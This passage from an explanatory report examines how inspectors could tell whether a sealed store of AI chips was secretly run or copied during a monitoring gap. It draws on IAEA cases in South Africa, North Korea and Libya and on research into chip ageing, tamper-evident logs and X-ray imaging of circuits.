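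The balance implied that South Africa should have had more highly enriched uranium than it declared. The agency's reports do not give the size of the difference. Cochran infers that it was probably between 88 and 105 kg of uranium-235, because South Africa had said publicly that the uncertainty was more than five times as large. A difference of that size could easily be a measurement error, but the same error could have hidden enough uranium for several weapons.

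In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), inspectors reported an "apparent discrepancy" and suggested that poor accounting for the leftovers might explain it. They said they had "found no evidence" that the list was incomplete, which is weaker than saying it was complete.

### Fifteen years of plant records

Inspectors then tried to calculate how much enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. The plant's records gave the number of working separation units, the flow and enrichment of its uranium and, from 1980, its electricity consumption. The agency's rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors recreated the plant's operation with hand calculators, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by PNNL, an American government laboratory.

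The second look at the records also shrank the discrepancy. Records of uranium recovered from the plant after it closed were especially useful, according to the inspectors von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives another reason, that inspectors added weapons uranium South Africa had not reported. The agency's audit does not support this, because it found that the weapons uranium was already back with the nuclear authorities, and under inspection, when the agreement took effect in September 1991.

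A larger commercial plant also had a discrepancy, which inspectors resolved more neatly. For one period, the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the leftovers than the accounting records did. Inspectors sampled the stored leftovers and found that the operating records were right. The accountants had entered inaccurate nominal values instead of measured ones, and correcting the entries removed most of the discrepancy.

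The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) stated that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. The same passage mentioned the uncertainties in old records, and von Baeckmann and his co-authors later wrote that some uncertainty remained. The agency's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries where the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. That conclusion also required wider inspection rights, which South Africa had granted in 2002.

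### Four conditions for recovering a past event

The two investigations suggest four conditions for reconstructing a past event. The event must have left a trace that would be different if it had not happened, and that trace must have remained undisturbed. Inspectors need records they can check against evidence independent of the government's declaration. The government must also cooperate by opening sites and answering questions.

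Inspectors can sometimes disprove a declaration without meeting all four conditions. North Korea supplied few records and blocked access to important sites, but a few samples were enough to undermine its claim of a single campaign. Confirming a true declaration takes more. South Africa came close to meeting every condition, and the agency still described its own conclusion only as reasonable.

In the example store, whether there is a trace depends on what the government did. Running all the chips for 60 days at 10 megawatts would use about 14,400 megawatt-hours of electricity, which a meter would normally record. Any added wear would be harder to interpret, because used chips are already worn, whereas purified plutonium starts with no americium. Copying a secret key might leave no trace.

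The government would have controlled any trace inside the hall for 60 days. North Korea emptied almost its whole reactor in less than a month, and wiping a server takes far less effort. Chips have one advantage over the fuel rods, which is that a chip keeps its serial number when someone moves it. Inspectors could still work out which server it came from if the register had recorded this. They could also damage the evidence themselves, because switching on servers to read their serial numbers would probably add new entries to the logs. They should therefore copy the storage drives and photograph the meters before they start the recount.

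### Records written afterwards

A cooperative owner could hand over records that somebody wrote after the event. In South Africa, the agency checked for this by taking samples of the records, and specialists from several countries, including some from the FBI, dated the ink and paper. According to PNNL, their results agreed with each other and with the dates on the documents. One inspector had never doubted the records. "I just don't think you could fake that," he said of the record keepers' individual habits, which he had learned to recognise after a while.

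Dating a page can show when it was written but can't confirm that its contents are true. South Africa's records were persuasive for other reasons too. They all came from the same nuclear corporation, but its staff had made them for different purposes, and inspectors could still check them against the leftover material. Most of the entries also dated from years when the operators had little reason to expect an inspector to read them.

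Records from the example store would be much weaker evidence. An idle hall produces almost nothing to record, and forging 60 days of zeros takes far less skill than forging 15 years of records from a working plant. The government would know that inspectors were going to read the log, and whoever controls a computer can usually change the dates on its files. Sending inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log each day would prevent the operator from rewriting it later, but not from entering false readings in the first place.

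A record from outside the hall would be stronger evidence than one from inside it. In the earlier example, a clean recount left the odds at 18 to 1 that the hall had been idle rather than secretly in use. Suppose an honest government would produce a clean log 95 per cent of the time and a cheating one could forge it 80 per cent of the time. A clean log would then raise the odds only to about 21 to 1. If the record came from a power company and a cheating government could falsify it only 5 per cent of the time, the odds would rise to 342 to 1. These percentages are invented, and the 5 per cent figure would be too low if the government owned the power company.

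Cooperation is also rarely complete. South Africa let inspectors into every site they asked to see, but withheld shipping papers that would have identified its foreign uranium suppliers. In 1992 its officials took inspectors to the abandoned nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert and claimed not to know exactly what had happened there. They were hiding the weapons programme while giving what inspectors later judged to be a consistent account of the uranium. A willing government may instead have few records left to hand over, a problem familiar from Iran's missing production records. The owner of the example store could be in that position after only 60 days. If the hall really was idle and the power company kept no readings, the owner could give inspectors full access and still be unable to prove that the hall had been idle.

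## Whether stored chips were run: wear, counters and power records

If the government ran the example store for 60 days and then switched it off, inspectors would find the right serial numbers and perhaps empty storage drives. But the chips would have aged slightly, and the hall would have used a lot of electricity. Engineers have studied chip ageing for years, partly to catch dealers who sell second-hand chips as new. Their methods would work well on a store of unused chips, but less well on the example store, whose chips had already been used for two years.

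### How use slows a chip

A processor contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that turn on when the voltage at a part called the gate passes a threshold. Use gradually raises that threshold. *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two main causes. In bias temperature instability, heat and the electric field at the gate break weak chemical bonds, and charge builds up in the gate's thin insulating layer. This charge opposes the voltage that turns the transistor on, so the transistor switches more slowly. The other cause is hot carriers, electrons that gain enough energy inside the transistor to enter the insulation and damage it. Bias temperature instability depends mainly on how long a transistor stays on and how hot it gets, while hot-carrier damage depends mainly on how often it switches.

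Engineers often measure the slowing with a ring oscillator, a loop made of an odd number of inverters. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so a loop with an odd number of them never settles. It oscillates at a frequency of

f = 1 / (2 × n × t)

where n is the number of inverters and t is the delay in each. If ageing makes the delay 1 per cent longer, the frequency falls by about 1 per cent.

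Some of this ageing reverses when the power goes off, because part of the trapped charge escapes. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, left worn microcontrollers unpowered for six weeks and found that their test for past use became about 7 per cent less accurate. They expected almost all of the recovery to happen within the first day. *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* (2014) found that recovery depends strongly on temperature and varies a good deal between transistors, as does the damage that remains. An inspector should therefore let chips rest for a few days before measuring them. Chips measured just after shutdown would look more worn than they will two months later, and that recovery could hide some wear from secret use.

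### Tests on second-hand chips

Most counterfeit chips are genuine ones that a dealer has taken from old equipment and sold as new. They are hard to spot because factories cannot make chips exactly alike, so a chip with some wear may still be faster than a new one. *A Statistical and Circuit Based Technique for Counterfeit Detection in Existing ICs* concludes that, because of this variation, the delay along a single path through a chip cannot reveal its age, although the relationship between several delays can. Guin et al. (2014) describe a test of this kind in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, which compares the pattern of delays in a suspect chip with the range found in new ones.

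In *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection*, Isaka, Shintani and colleagues (2022) used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange, so they could fill each chip with ring oscillators. Neighbouring oscillators run at similar speeds on a new chip, but use slows those near busy circuits. The researchers bought 35 new chips and ran nine of them for one to six hours at 135°C, which ages a chip faster. They roughly estimated that this was equivalent to 3 to 18 days of normal use. They then let the chips rest for about five days before testing them.

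Other tests use a chip's internal memory. Each memory cell has two matching halves, and when the power comes on, the faster half decides whether the cell starts as a 1 or a 0. If software keeps the same value in a cell for months, one half wears more than the other, which can change the starting value. Williams and colleagues looked for the resulting bias in starting values across whole memories, and *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) used memory responses that are especially sensitive to ageing.

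| Test | What the researchers tested | Shortest use detected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaka and colleagues | 35 FPGAs, nine of them aged | About 6 days | Missed one of nine used chips, no false alarms |
| *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* | Off-the-shelf microcontrollers | 9 days | Below 1 in 10,000 in both directions |
| Williams and colleagues | 18 new microcontrollers, and five aged ones running ordinary software | About 1 month | 17 to 27 per cent wrong after five months' use |
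| Guin et al. | Simulated circuits | 3 months | None |

These error rates come from favourable conditions. Isaka and colleagues chose the threshold between new and used chips after seeing the results, and the one chip they missed had aged by only about three days. An older method they tried on the same chips caught none of the nine. Williams and colleagues extrapolated from a few physical chips to a simulated population of 1,000 new and 1,000 used ones. Artificial ageing is common in this field, but *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) examines devices that aged in real service. It also estimates how long they ran, not just whether they ran, which is closer to what inspectors would need.

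Manufacturers can make past use easier to detect by building a sensor into the chip. *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*, by Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues, reviews designs that place two identical ring oscillators side by side. One runs whenever the chip does and the other stays off except during tests, so the difference between them indicates how long the chip has run. The shortest use that such sensors could detect fell from one month in 2012 to three days in 2016, although the later design misjudged some chips. A patent, *Detection of Recovered Integrated Circuits*, reports results from manufactured test chips as well as simulations. In 2020, however, Williams and colleagues knew of no product that included such a sensor.

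Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on used AI accelerators such as the H100. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) studies how these chips age, but in simulation. Adaptive voltage scaling adjusts a chip's supply voltage to suit its condition. If a chip raised its voltage to make up for slower transistors, an inspector who measured only its speed might see no ageing.

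### Two more months on a two-year-old chip

Most of these tests separate used chips from new ones. Telling 24 months of use from 26, as the example store requires, is much harder because chips age fastest at the start. A common approximation is

slowing = A × (time in use)^n

where A depends on the chip and its working conditions. Williams and colleagues use 0.25 for the exponent n. The reaction-diffusion model, a standard theory of bias temperature instability, gives 1/6, or about 0.17, if the hydrogen freed from the broken bonds spreads as molecules. A value of 0.2 lies between them. It also fits an observation by Williams and colleagues, who found that the first 4.6 months produced just over 60 per cent of the change they measured over five years. With an exponent of 0.2, the formula gives 60 per cent.

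For a chip with 730 days of use, 60 more days at the same load multiply the slowing by

(790 / 730)^0.2 = 1.016

The extra use therefore adds about 1.6 per cent to the chip's existing slowing. If two years of work had made the chip 4 per cent slower, the 60 days would slow it by another 0.06 per cent. An unused chip of the same type would slow by about 2.4 per cent in its first 60 days of use, nearly 40 times as much. The 1.6 per cent becomes 1.4 with an exponent of 0.17 and 2.0 with one of 0.25. Hot-carrier damage may make the curve steeper. In a simulation reported by Guin et al. that included both kinds of ageing, a circuit slowed by around 10 per cent in one year and 17 per cent in four. This implies an exponent of nearly 0.4, and the 60 days would then add about 3 per cent to the existing slowing.

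The closest real test took place at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, where 298 FPGAs had been running since 2017. Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, measured 100 ring oscillators on each chip during two shutdowns six months apart, using the same test program both times. The median oscillator had slowed by 0.05 per cent. A few had sped up, perhaps because a software update had moved the work to other parts of the chip, but the median reading fell on every chip. In separate readings taken every two hours for 280 days, the median slowing was 0.064 per cent.

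These figures roughly fit the formula. Comparison with unused spares suggested that seven years of service had slowed the chips by 3 to 5 per cent. With an exponent of 0.2, the formula predicts that they would slow by a further 0.04 to 0.07 per cent in the next six months. Inspectors can therefore measure a change as small as the one expected in the example store, at least on chips that accept custom test circuits. The XFEL chips use older technology than an H100, and radiation from the accelerator may have contributed to their ageing.

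### Measuring the chips before sealing

An H100's circuits are fixed, but Alnuayri and colleagues say that modern chips already contain ring oscillators for checking manufacturing quality. Inspectors might need Nvidia's help to read them. If they could not read them, they would need a cruder test, such as finding the highest clock speed at which each chip still calculates correctly.

Suppose the crude test typically misjudges the change in a chip's speed by 0.5 per cent. That figure is invented, but an error of that size would completely hide a change of 0.06 per cent in a single chip. Averaging over N chips reduces the error to

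0.5 per cent / √N

With 10,000 chips it falls to 0.005 per cent, and the expected change is more than 12 times as large.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from chip to chip. If the hall is warmer on the second visit, or the new test equipment reads 0.1 per cent low, all 10,000 results will be wrong in the same direction. Inspectors could check for this by keeping some matching chips switched off in their own custody and measuring them at the same time. They would need many of these chips, because even a group of 300 would have an error of about 0.03 per cent, half the size of the change they were looking for.

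Even a perfect test after the gap would be of little use if nobody had measured the chips before it, because inspectors would have no earlier average speed to compare with the present one. Lanzieri and colleagues had this problem at the XFEL, because nobody had measured the 298 chips before installing them. They compared the chips with seven unused spares instead, although readings from the working chips ranged from 270 to 400 megahertz. Chips exposed to more radiation tended to be slower, except that the most heavily exposed quarter did not quite fit the pattern. Those chips may have been faster when new, but the researchers could not check.

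Inspectors should therefore measure the chips a few days after the operator cuts the power, but before sealing the hall. The same measurements would help them recognise a substituted chip. At the XFEL, staff replaced one board between the two shutdowns with one previously used at another facility. The new board's readings were 11 per cent lower than the old one's, a difference more than 200 times the usual change.

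Wear is much less useful for detecting a short run. The stored chips could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in a little over a day. Two days at full load would slow them by about 0.002 per cent, less than half the error that remains after averaging over all 10,000 chips. Finding no measurable wear could therefore be good evidence against two months of heavy use, but it would not rule out a two-day run.

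A violator might also try to reverse the wear. Williams and colleagues estimate that undoing five years of memory wear would take about a week per chip if the violator could raise the memory's voltage, and about 2.8 years of running hot on a chip model whose built-in regulator prevents this. Undoing two months of wear would take less time. A memory test depends on the balance between the two halves of a cell, which a violator can restore by wearing the other half. Slowing across a whole chip can't be reversed this way, so the violator could only let the chips rest, perhaps in a heated room to speed up the recovery.

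### Counters and logs

A counter that records hours of use keeps rising steadily as the chip runs, while wear levels off. A chip that had run continuously for two years would show 17,520 hours, and 60 more days would add 1,440. An inspector who had written down the first number would almost certainly notice the change.

Servers already contain counters of this sort. Storage drives usually record their total hours powered on and the total data written to them, and the small controller that manages a server normally logs each start. The flash memory in a drive also wears as the server writes to it, which gives a rough physical check on the recorded amount of data written. But an operator could remove the original drives, train a model using others, and put the originals back.

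All these counters depend on firmware, so an owner who can replace the firmware may be able to change the totals. Guin et al. describe a design that prevents erasure by storing the count in antifuse memory, which a chip can write to only once. One version counts clock cycles and another counts changes in selected signals. Unlike a wear sensor, neither depends on how quickly a particular chip ages. The manufacturer has to build the counter into the chip, so it would not help with existing chips. It would also have to keep counting under any firmware, because an owner who could stop the count would not need to erase it.

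More advanced chips could record what they were doing as well as how long they ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, and considers this the most transparent of the six approaches it examines. It also warns of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and says insecure chips might have to be replaced. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that neither side will trust a processor it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. This distrust matters most if the government that owns the store also has authority over the company that designed the chips, because that government could order the company to approve firmware that always reports the chip as idle.

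Inspectors should read every counter, because a government hiding its use of the chips might have overlooked one. Unchanged totals would be much weaker evidence that the hall had been idle than a changed total would be that the chips had run.

### Electricity, heat and staff

A hall of this size draws roughly 10 megawatts at full load. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then comparing the estimate with what the owner has declared. Inspectors would have to account for every job in a working data centre, but the owner of a powered-down store has declared no computing, so they need only look for a load that should not be there.

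How easily power records reveal secret use depends on how detailed the readings are. Running the hall at full load for one day uses 240 megawatt-hours, which would be obvious in daily readings from a meter that served only that hall. If the hall shared a meter with a campus drawing 200 megawatts, the same day would add less than 0.2 per cent to the monthly total. Two months of secret use at full load would add 5 per cent to the total for those months, which the operator would have to explain.

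The operator could avoid the grid by using generators. Running the hall on diesel for 60 days would take nearly 4 million litres, or about two tanker loads a day, and the deliveries would leave invoices and perhaps appear in satellite images. A short run is again harder to catch, because many data centres keep a day or more of fuel on site for power cuts. An operator might exceed the training limit using only that fuel, without buying electricity, and replace the fuel later. Inspectors should therefore record the fuel level and the generators' running hours when they seal the hall.

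Almost all the electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. If the hall used only evaporation for cooling, it would need about 350 tonnes of water a day, which a water meter would record. The heat soon disperses, so it is evidence only if somebody recorded it at the time, for example with a thermal camera on a satellite. Inspectors who return after a gap could ask governments and satellite companies to search their archives for images of the site.

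Restarting 1,250 servers would also take people, including electricians, cooling technicians and the researchers running the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* regards interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple measures with precedents in other fields. It describes their effectiveness as uncertain, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Interviewers could check the answers against gate logs, shift rosters and contractors' invoices, for example by asking a technician who says the hall was empty in March to explain 12 night shifts there.

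### Recorders that keep running

Inspectors would have less to reconstruct if some instruments kept working after they left and, unlike the cameras in Iran, regularly sent out a fingerprint of their data.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A power recorder could calculate one each day:

today's hash = hash of (yesterday's hash + today's readings)

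Each hash depends on all the earlier ones. The recorder would send each hash, typically 32 bytes long, to the inspectors and keep the readings in the hall. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the readings, so a government might allow this even if it refused to share footage. When the inspectors returned, the government would give them the readings and they would recalculate the hashes. If anybody had changed or deleted an entry after its hash was sent, the hashes would no longer match.

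Cankaya proposes a larger version for working data centres. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between machines, and the other side would receive only signed hashes of that data. That side could later demand randomly chosen pieces of the original data and have them checked in a secure facility. If someone switched the devices off, the missing hashes would show when.

If the government cut the connection on the first day of the gap, the hashes would protect only what the recorder had measured before then. The recorder could keep running on its own, and one drawing five watts would need only about 7 kilowatt-hours of battery capacity for 60 days. But its later records would be reliable only if the government had not tampered with it. Cankaya doubts that seals and tamper-proof cases alone can stop a capable state in the near future, and so assumes that cameras, sensors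 or guards will watch the equipment, but nobody is watching in this example. The government might not need to open the recorder, since it could power the servers through a cable that the recorder's sensor does not measure.

A recorder would still make cheating riskier. The government would have to deceive the device for the whole run and leave no sign of having done so, instead of just switching the power on and later off. Cankaya argues that a government that wants to cheat unnoticed will hold back if the likely consequences of getting caught outweigh the gain. The deterrent weakens if the government can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and a device left alone for two months may well malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how they will investigate a mismatch.

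### What the chips were doing

Any of this evidence might show that the chips ran, but it would reveal much less about what they computed. A forbidden training run would use about as much electricity in 60 days as some other demanding calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as "likely difficult" to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power consumption when a state is trying to hide that work. Inspectors might do better with temporary access to the code and a chance to learn what known jobs look like, but in the example they have neither the code nor a detailed power record.

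Wear is a poor guide too. At the XFEL, the parts of the chips that slowed most included those that communicated with external memory and those that did much of the calculation. A similar map of an AI chip might show which circuits had been busy, but many permitted jobs would use the same circuits as a forbidden one. The memory test by Williams and colleagues works best when software leaves the same values in memory for a long time. When they filled the memory with ordinary English text, accuracy fell to between 64 and 70 per cent. Training constantly overwrites much of a chip's memory, so it would probably leave an even fainter imprint.

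Network records are more useful for showing whether the results left the hall. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre by cable, so that an auditor could later ask to see that traffic. In a store that is supposed to be switched off, almost any traffic would be suspicious. The device would not directly prevent secret computing, and it covers only the cables. The researchers leave physical monitoring of the building to others, so the device would not detect someone carrying the finished model out on a storage drive.

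## Whether anything was copied: the Khan network's files and the contents of a chip

A recount cannot reveal copying, because copying leaves the originals in place. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem when they investigated the smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network sold drawings and computer files as well as centrifuges and other equipment, and nobody knows how many copies of the drawings and files still exist.

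### From Urenco's drawings to warhead files

From 1972 Khan worked in Amsterdam for Urenco, a European consortium that was developing centrifuges to make fuel for power stations. By the time he left for Pakistan in December 1975, he had copied the consortium's most advanced centrifuge designs, according to Collins and Frantz in *Fallout*. The Dutch security service had suspected him since October and planned to arrest him, but senior Dutch officials objected, and the CIA advised watching him instead. Nobody understood what he had taken until years later.

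A later Dutch government inquiry said in its public report that it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had taken secret data or given it to a foreign power, but it considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time in building a pilot enrichment plant. Some of the doubt in the public version came from censorship. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear energy, parliament received a censored version. Officials had reported in July 1979 that Khan had got hold of parts of a very advanced centrifuge design, but the public learned this only in 2005, when journalists released the full report.

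Libya bought weapon designs from Khan's network in late 2001 or early 2002 and handed them over when it gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) identifies the main design as a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The documents were stored outside Libya under an IAEA seal, which secured only Libya's copy. In its final report on Libya in 2008, the IAEA said that members of the network had held substantial other information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran. The IAEA also said that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination".

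Some of those files were in Switzerland, on computers belonging to Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers who supplied Khan and also worked for the CIA. Swiss investigators seized the files in 2004. Encryption made the files hard to read, but they found designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya. Albright reports that a senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners had the only copies and wondered how anyone could recover designs without knowing who had them. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the design reportedly also turned up on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities.

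The CIA had shown how quickly someone could make such a copy. Collins and Frantz write that a CIA team broke into a home in the Swiss village of Jenins in June 2003, with orders to copy every document and computer file in it. One team member attached a device the size of a deck of cards to the computer's hard drive and downloaded everything. The team expected to be out within a couple of hours, and the Swiss authorities knew nothing about the break-in.

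### Copies the Swiss government missed

In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything its investigators had seized from the Tinners, saying it wanted to keep the material away from terrorists. The IAEA supervised the work. A Swiss parliamentary oversight committee, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, called the destruction disproportionate in *Affaire Tinner* (2009), partly because there had been no serious security alert in the 16 months since the justice ministry learned about the weapon designs. The government destroyed about 500 gigabytes in some 900,000 files, according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*.

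At the end of 2008, federal prosecutors found copies of some of the same documents in their own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The government kept these until the Tinners' convictions became final, then destroyed nearly all of them while IAEA representatives watched. No document the government had decided to destroy remained in Switzerland, according to the Conseil fédéral's *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013).

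The government could vouch for its own archives, but hardly for every private drive in the country. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial in 2012, wrote that the Tinners were still suspected of possessing centrifuge and weapon designs. Prosecutors had opposed Marco Tinner's release on bail for a similar reason, according to Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA*. Other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA had also received some of the evidence.

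Switzerland was in a much better position than a foreign inspector would be, because it wanted to find every copy in its own offices and could search them whenever it liked. Albright and Rietz think it failed partly because the destruction order was so secret that officials could not organise a proper search.

### What inspectors could conclude about documents

The IAEA used two grades of confidence in its report on Libya. It called a statement "consistent" if it agreed with everything the agency had found, and "not inconsistent" if the agency had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible to contradict it.

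Libya's account of the advanced centrifuge parts it had bought received the higher grade because inspectors could compare it with the equipment, environmental samples, payment records and shipping papers. Its statements about design documents, and some of its statements about equipment and material, received only the lower one. Inspectors couldn't show that Libya had done nothing with its weapon designs, so they visited military workshops and research institutes, found no sign of weapons work, and concluded that Libya lacked the capability to make the components.

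One set of documents did contain clues that part of it might be missing. In the 1980s Libya had acquired designs for nuclear fuel facilities on microfiche, sheets of film that hold tiny photographs of pages. The two boxes it showed inspectors were not numbered consecutively, and the designs lacked some core parts. Inspectors traced engineers who had worked on the projects in 1986, but the engineers had never known who the client was. Libya said it had received nothing else. A folder of computer files may not contain even these clues, since whoever copies it can leave out files and rename the rest.

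It is also unclear whether Iran bought the advanced warhead design. On a programme carried by the American broadcaster KPBS (2008), Albright stressed that there was no evidence it had. But he pointed out that a government with good blueprints might feel able to postpone further weapons research. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran apparently stopped such research in about 2003. Iran might have stopped because it had given up, or because it already had what it needed. Inspectors returning to a chip store would find a quiet site similarly hard to interpret, because a government that had copied what it wanted would have no reason to go back.

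### What there is to copy in a chip store

The example store contains four things that somebody might want to copy.

| What could be copied | Is it the same in every chip of that model? | Main use of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout | Yes | Helping engineers design another chip |
| Firmware | Yes, within one version | Looking for weaknesses |
| Secret keys | No, each chip normally has its own | Answering remote checks in that chip's name |
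| Data on storage drives | No | Using a trained model elsewhere |

The store's owner had the chips for two years before inspectors sealed the hall, and one chip would have been enough to study the layout and firmware, so the 60-day gap gave it almost no new opportunity to copy either. Inspectors should worry more that the firmware was altered. They can check by comparing the firmware on each chip with the manufacturer's version, provided they trust the manufacturer and can read the chip without relying on its firmware.

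Data on the drives is easier to copy and more immediately useful. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. Copying it at three gigabytes a second would take about 11 minutes. If the model belonged to the hall's owner, they probably had another copy and would gain little from the gap. The gap would matter more if the treaty had required the owner to delete its other copies, or if the data belonged to a foreign company that had rented the servers.

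A hash taken before the gap would show whether anybody had changed the file, but reading the file would leave the hash unchanged. Some drives count how much data they have sent out, so an inspector who had noted the earlier total might detect a full copy. But this counter, like the server's others, could be falsified. It would be simpler to remove the drives before sealing the hall and either destroy them or store them somewhere the host government does not control.

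### Taking a chip apart or X-raying it

The traditional way to copy a chip's layout is delayering, in which an analyst strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each layer under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so a full recount of the example store would find one missing. But a government would hardly need to use a registered chip, because the draft treaty leaves small groups of chips undeclared.

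X-rays can show the inside of a chip without stripping away its layers. The most detailed images come from ptychography, in which a narrow X-ray beam moves across the chip in overlapping spots. A detector records how each spot scatters the rays, and a computer calculates what structure would produce those patterns. Combining views from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

The method usually requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. According to *SLS-2*, an article on the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, researchers there imaged a region of an Intel chip 10 micrometres wide at 15-nanometre resolution in 2017. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that a variant called laminography, which suits flat objects, reached 18.9 nanometres on a chip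 made with 16-nanometre technology. Laboratory machines are much coarser. Commercial ones typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a faster instrument that can image features of 160 nanometres. The smallest features on modern chips are about 10 nanometres or less.

A chip may not work after being examined by these methods, even though researchers call them non-destructive. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) uses the word because the measurement can be repeated, and mentions that the chip stops working during preparation. In *BeST*, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026) exposed the silicon of a commercial microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning the chip.

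A government could put a dead chip back in its server with the serial number still on it. Inspectors who only read labels would count the chip as present. They would notice that it had failed if they switched on every chip and queried its ID. Some chips in a store of 10,000 will have failed for ordinary reasons, so inspectors would need a list of those that worked before monitoring lapsed.

The largest obstacle to X-ray copying is the chip's area. The main piece of silicon in an H100 covers 814 square millimetres and is about 28 millimetres across. Gruen and colleagues imaged a region about 42 micrometres across, and even that would need 16 billion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, on an ordinary grid. Covering the H100's silicon would take more than 450,000 such regions.

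Scan times can be scaled up in the same way. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) gives 12.51 hours for a patch of 25.1 by 93.2 micrometres, or 0.00234 square millimetres. For a whole H100 at that rate,

814 / 0.00234 × 12.51 hours ≈ 4.35 million hours

or about 500 years. In 60 days the same instrument would cover roughly a three-thousandth of the chip.

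This is a rough estimate, and faster methods exist. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports recording flat images at up to 273 square micrometres a second. At that speed, one view of an H100 would take about 35 days. But all the chip's layers would overlap in that view, and separating them usually takes hundreds of views. The upgraded Swiss source should provide about 40 times as many usable X-rays. If the whole increase went into speed, the 500 years would shrink to about 12.

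A copyist could also scan only one copy of each repeated part of the chip. The full H100 design contains 144 copies of the same processing unit. If each covers about 3 square millimetres, scanning one would take nearly two years at the slower rate. A government that wanted the layout would probably choose delayering, and would have no reason to wait for a lapse in monitoring.

An image of the layout is also not a usable design, because engineers would have to work out what billions of transistors do. Checking whether a scanned layout matches its designers' description is a related task, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open research problem. Inspectors would like to do this because it could reveal hidden circuits, so better scanning would help them as well as people trying to copy chips.

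### Copied keys

Some proposals would let inspectors check chips remotely, with each chip signing its replies with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which a chip would reply to servers in several parts of the world, and the time each reply took would indicate roughly where the chip was. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

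Copied keys would cause harm after the recount, when inspectors leave and rely on signed replies that another device may be able to produce. The inspectors would not know which of the 10,000 keys to distrust. They might catch a copied key if two devices used it in different places at the same time, but a careful violator would avoid such overlap, and even then inspectors would detect the key's use, possibly long after the copying.

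If the hardware allows it, inspectors can give every chip a new key after checking that nobody has tampered with the chips. Replies signed with the new keys would then be reliable. But replacing the keys would not show whether anyone had copied the old ones, or make messages signed during the gap reliable. Even daily messages from every chip throughout the 60-day gap would be weak evidence that the chips were in the hall if the government might have had the keys. Inspectors could still rely on messages they had received before anyone could have copied the keys, but the government might have forged and backdated a signed log that it produced afterwards.

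If the manufacturer has built a key permanently into a chip, inspectors may have to replace the chip or give up checking it remotely. They could still use seals and visits, which do not depend on the chip's secrets.

### A design without a factory

A copied layout is of little use to a government that cannot make the chip. TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, in one of the world's most advanced chip factories. The factory prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, most of which comes from three companies. A layout is designed for one factory's process, so another factory would have to redo much of the work even with the complete drawings. The H100 also dates from 2022, and newer chips outperform it.

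Khan's customers show how much a design's value can depend on who has it. Libya obtained centrifuge designs in 1991 and, according to the IAEA, thought they were not worth what it had paid. It later ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type from the network. It received many parts, but none of the rotating ones, and never produced enriched uranium.

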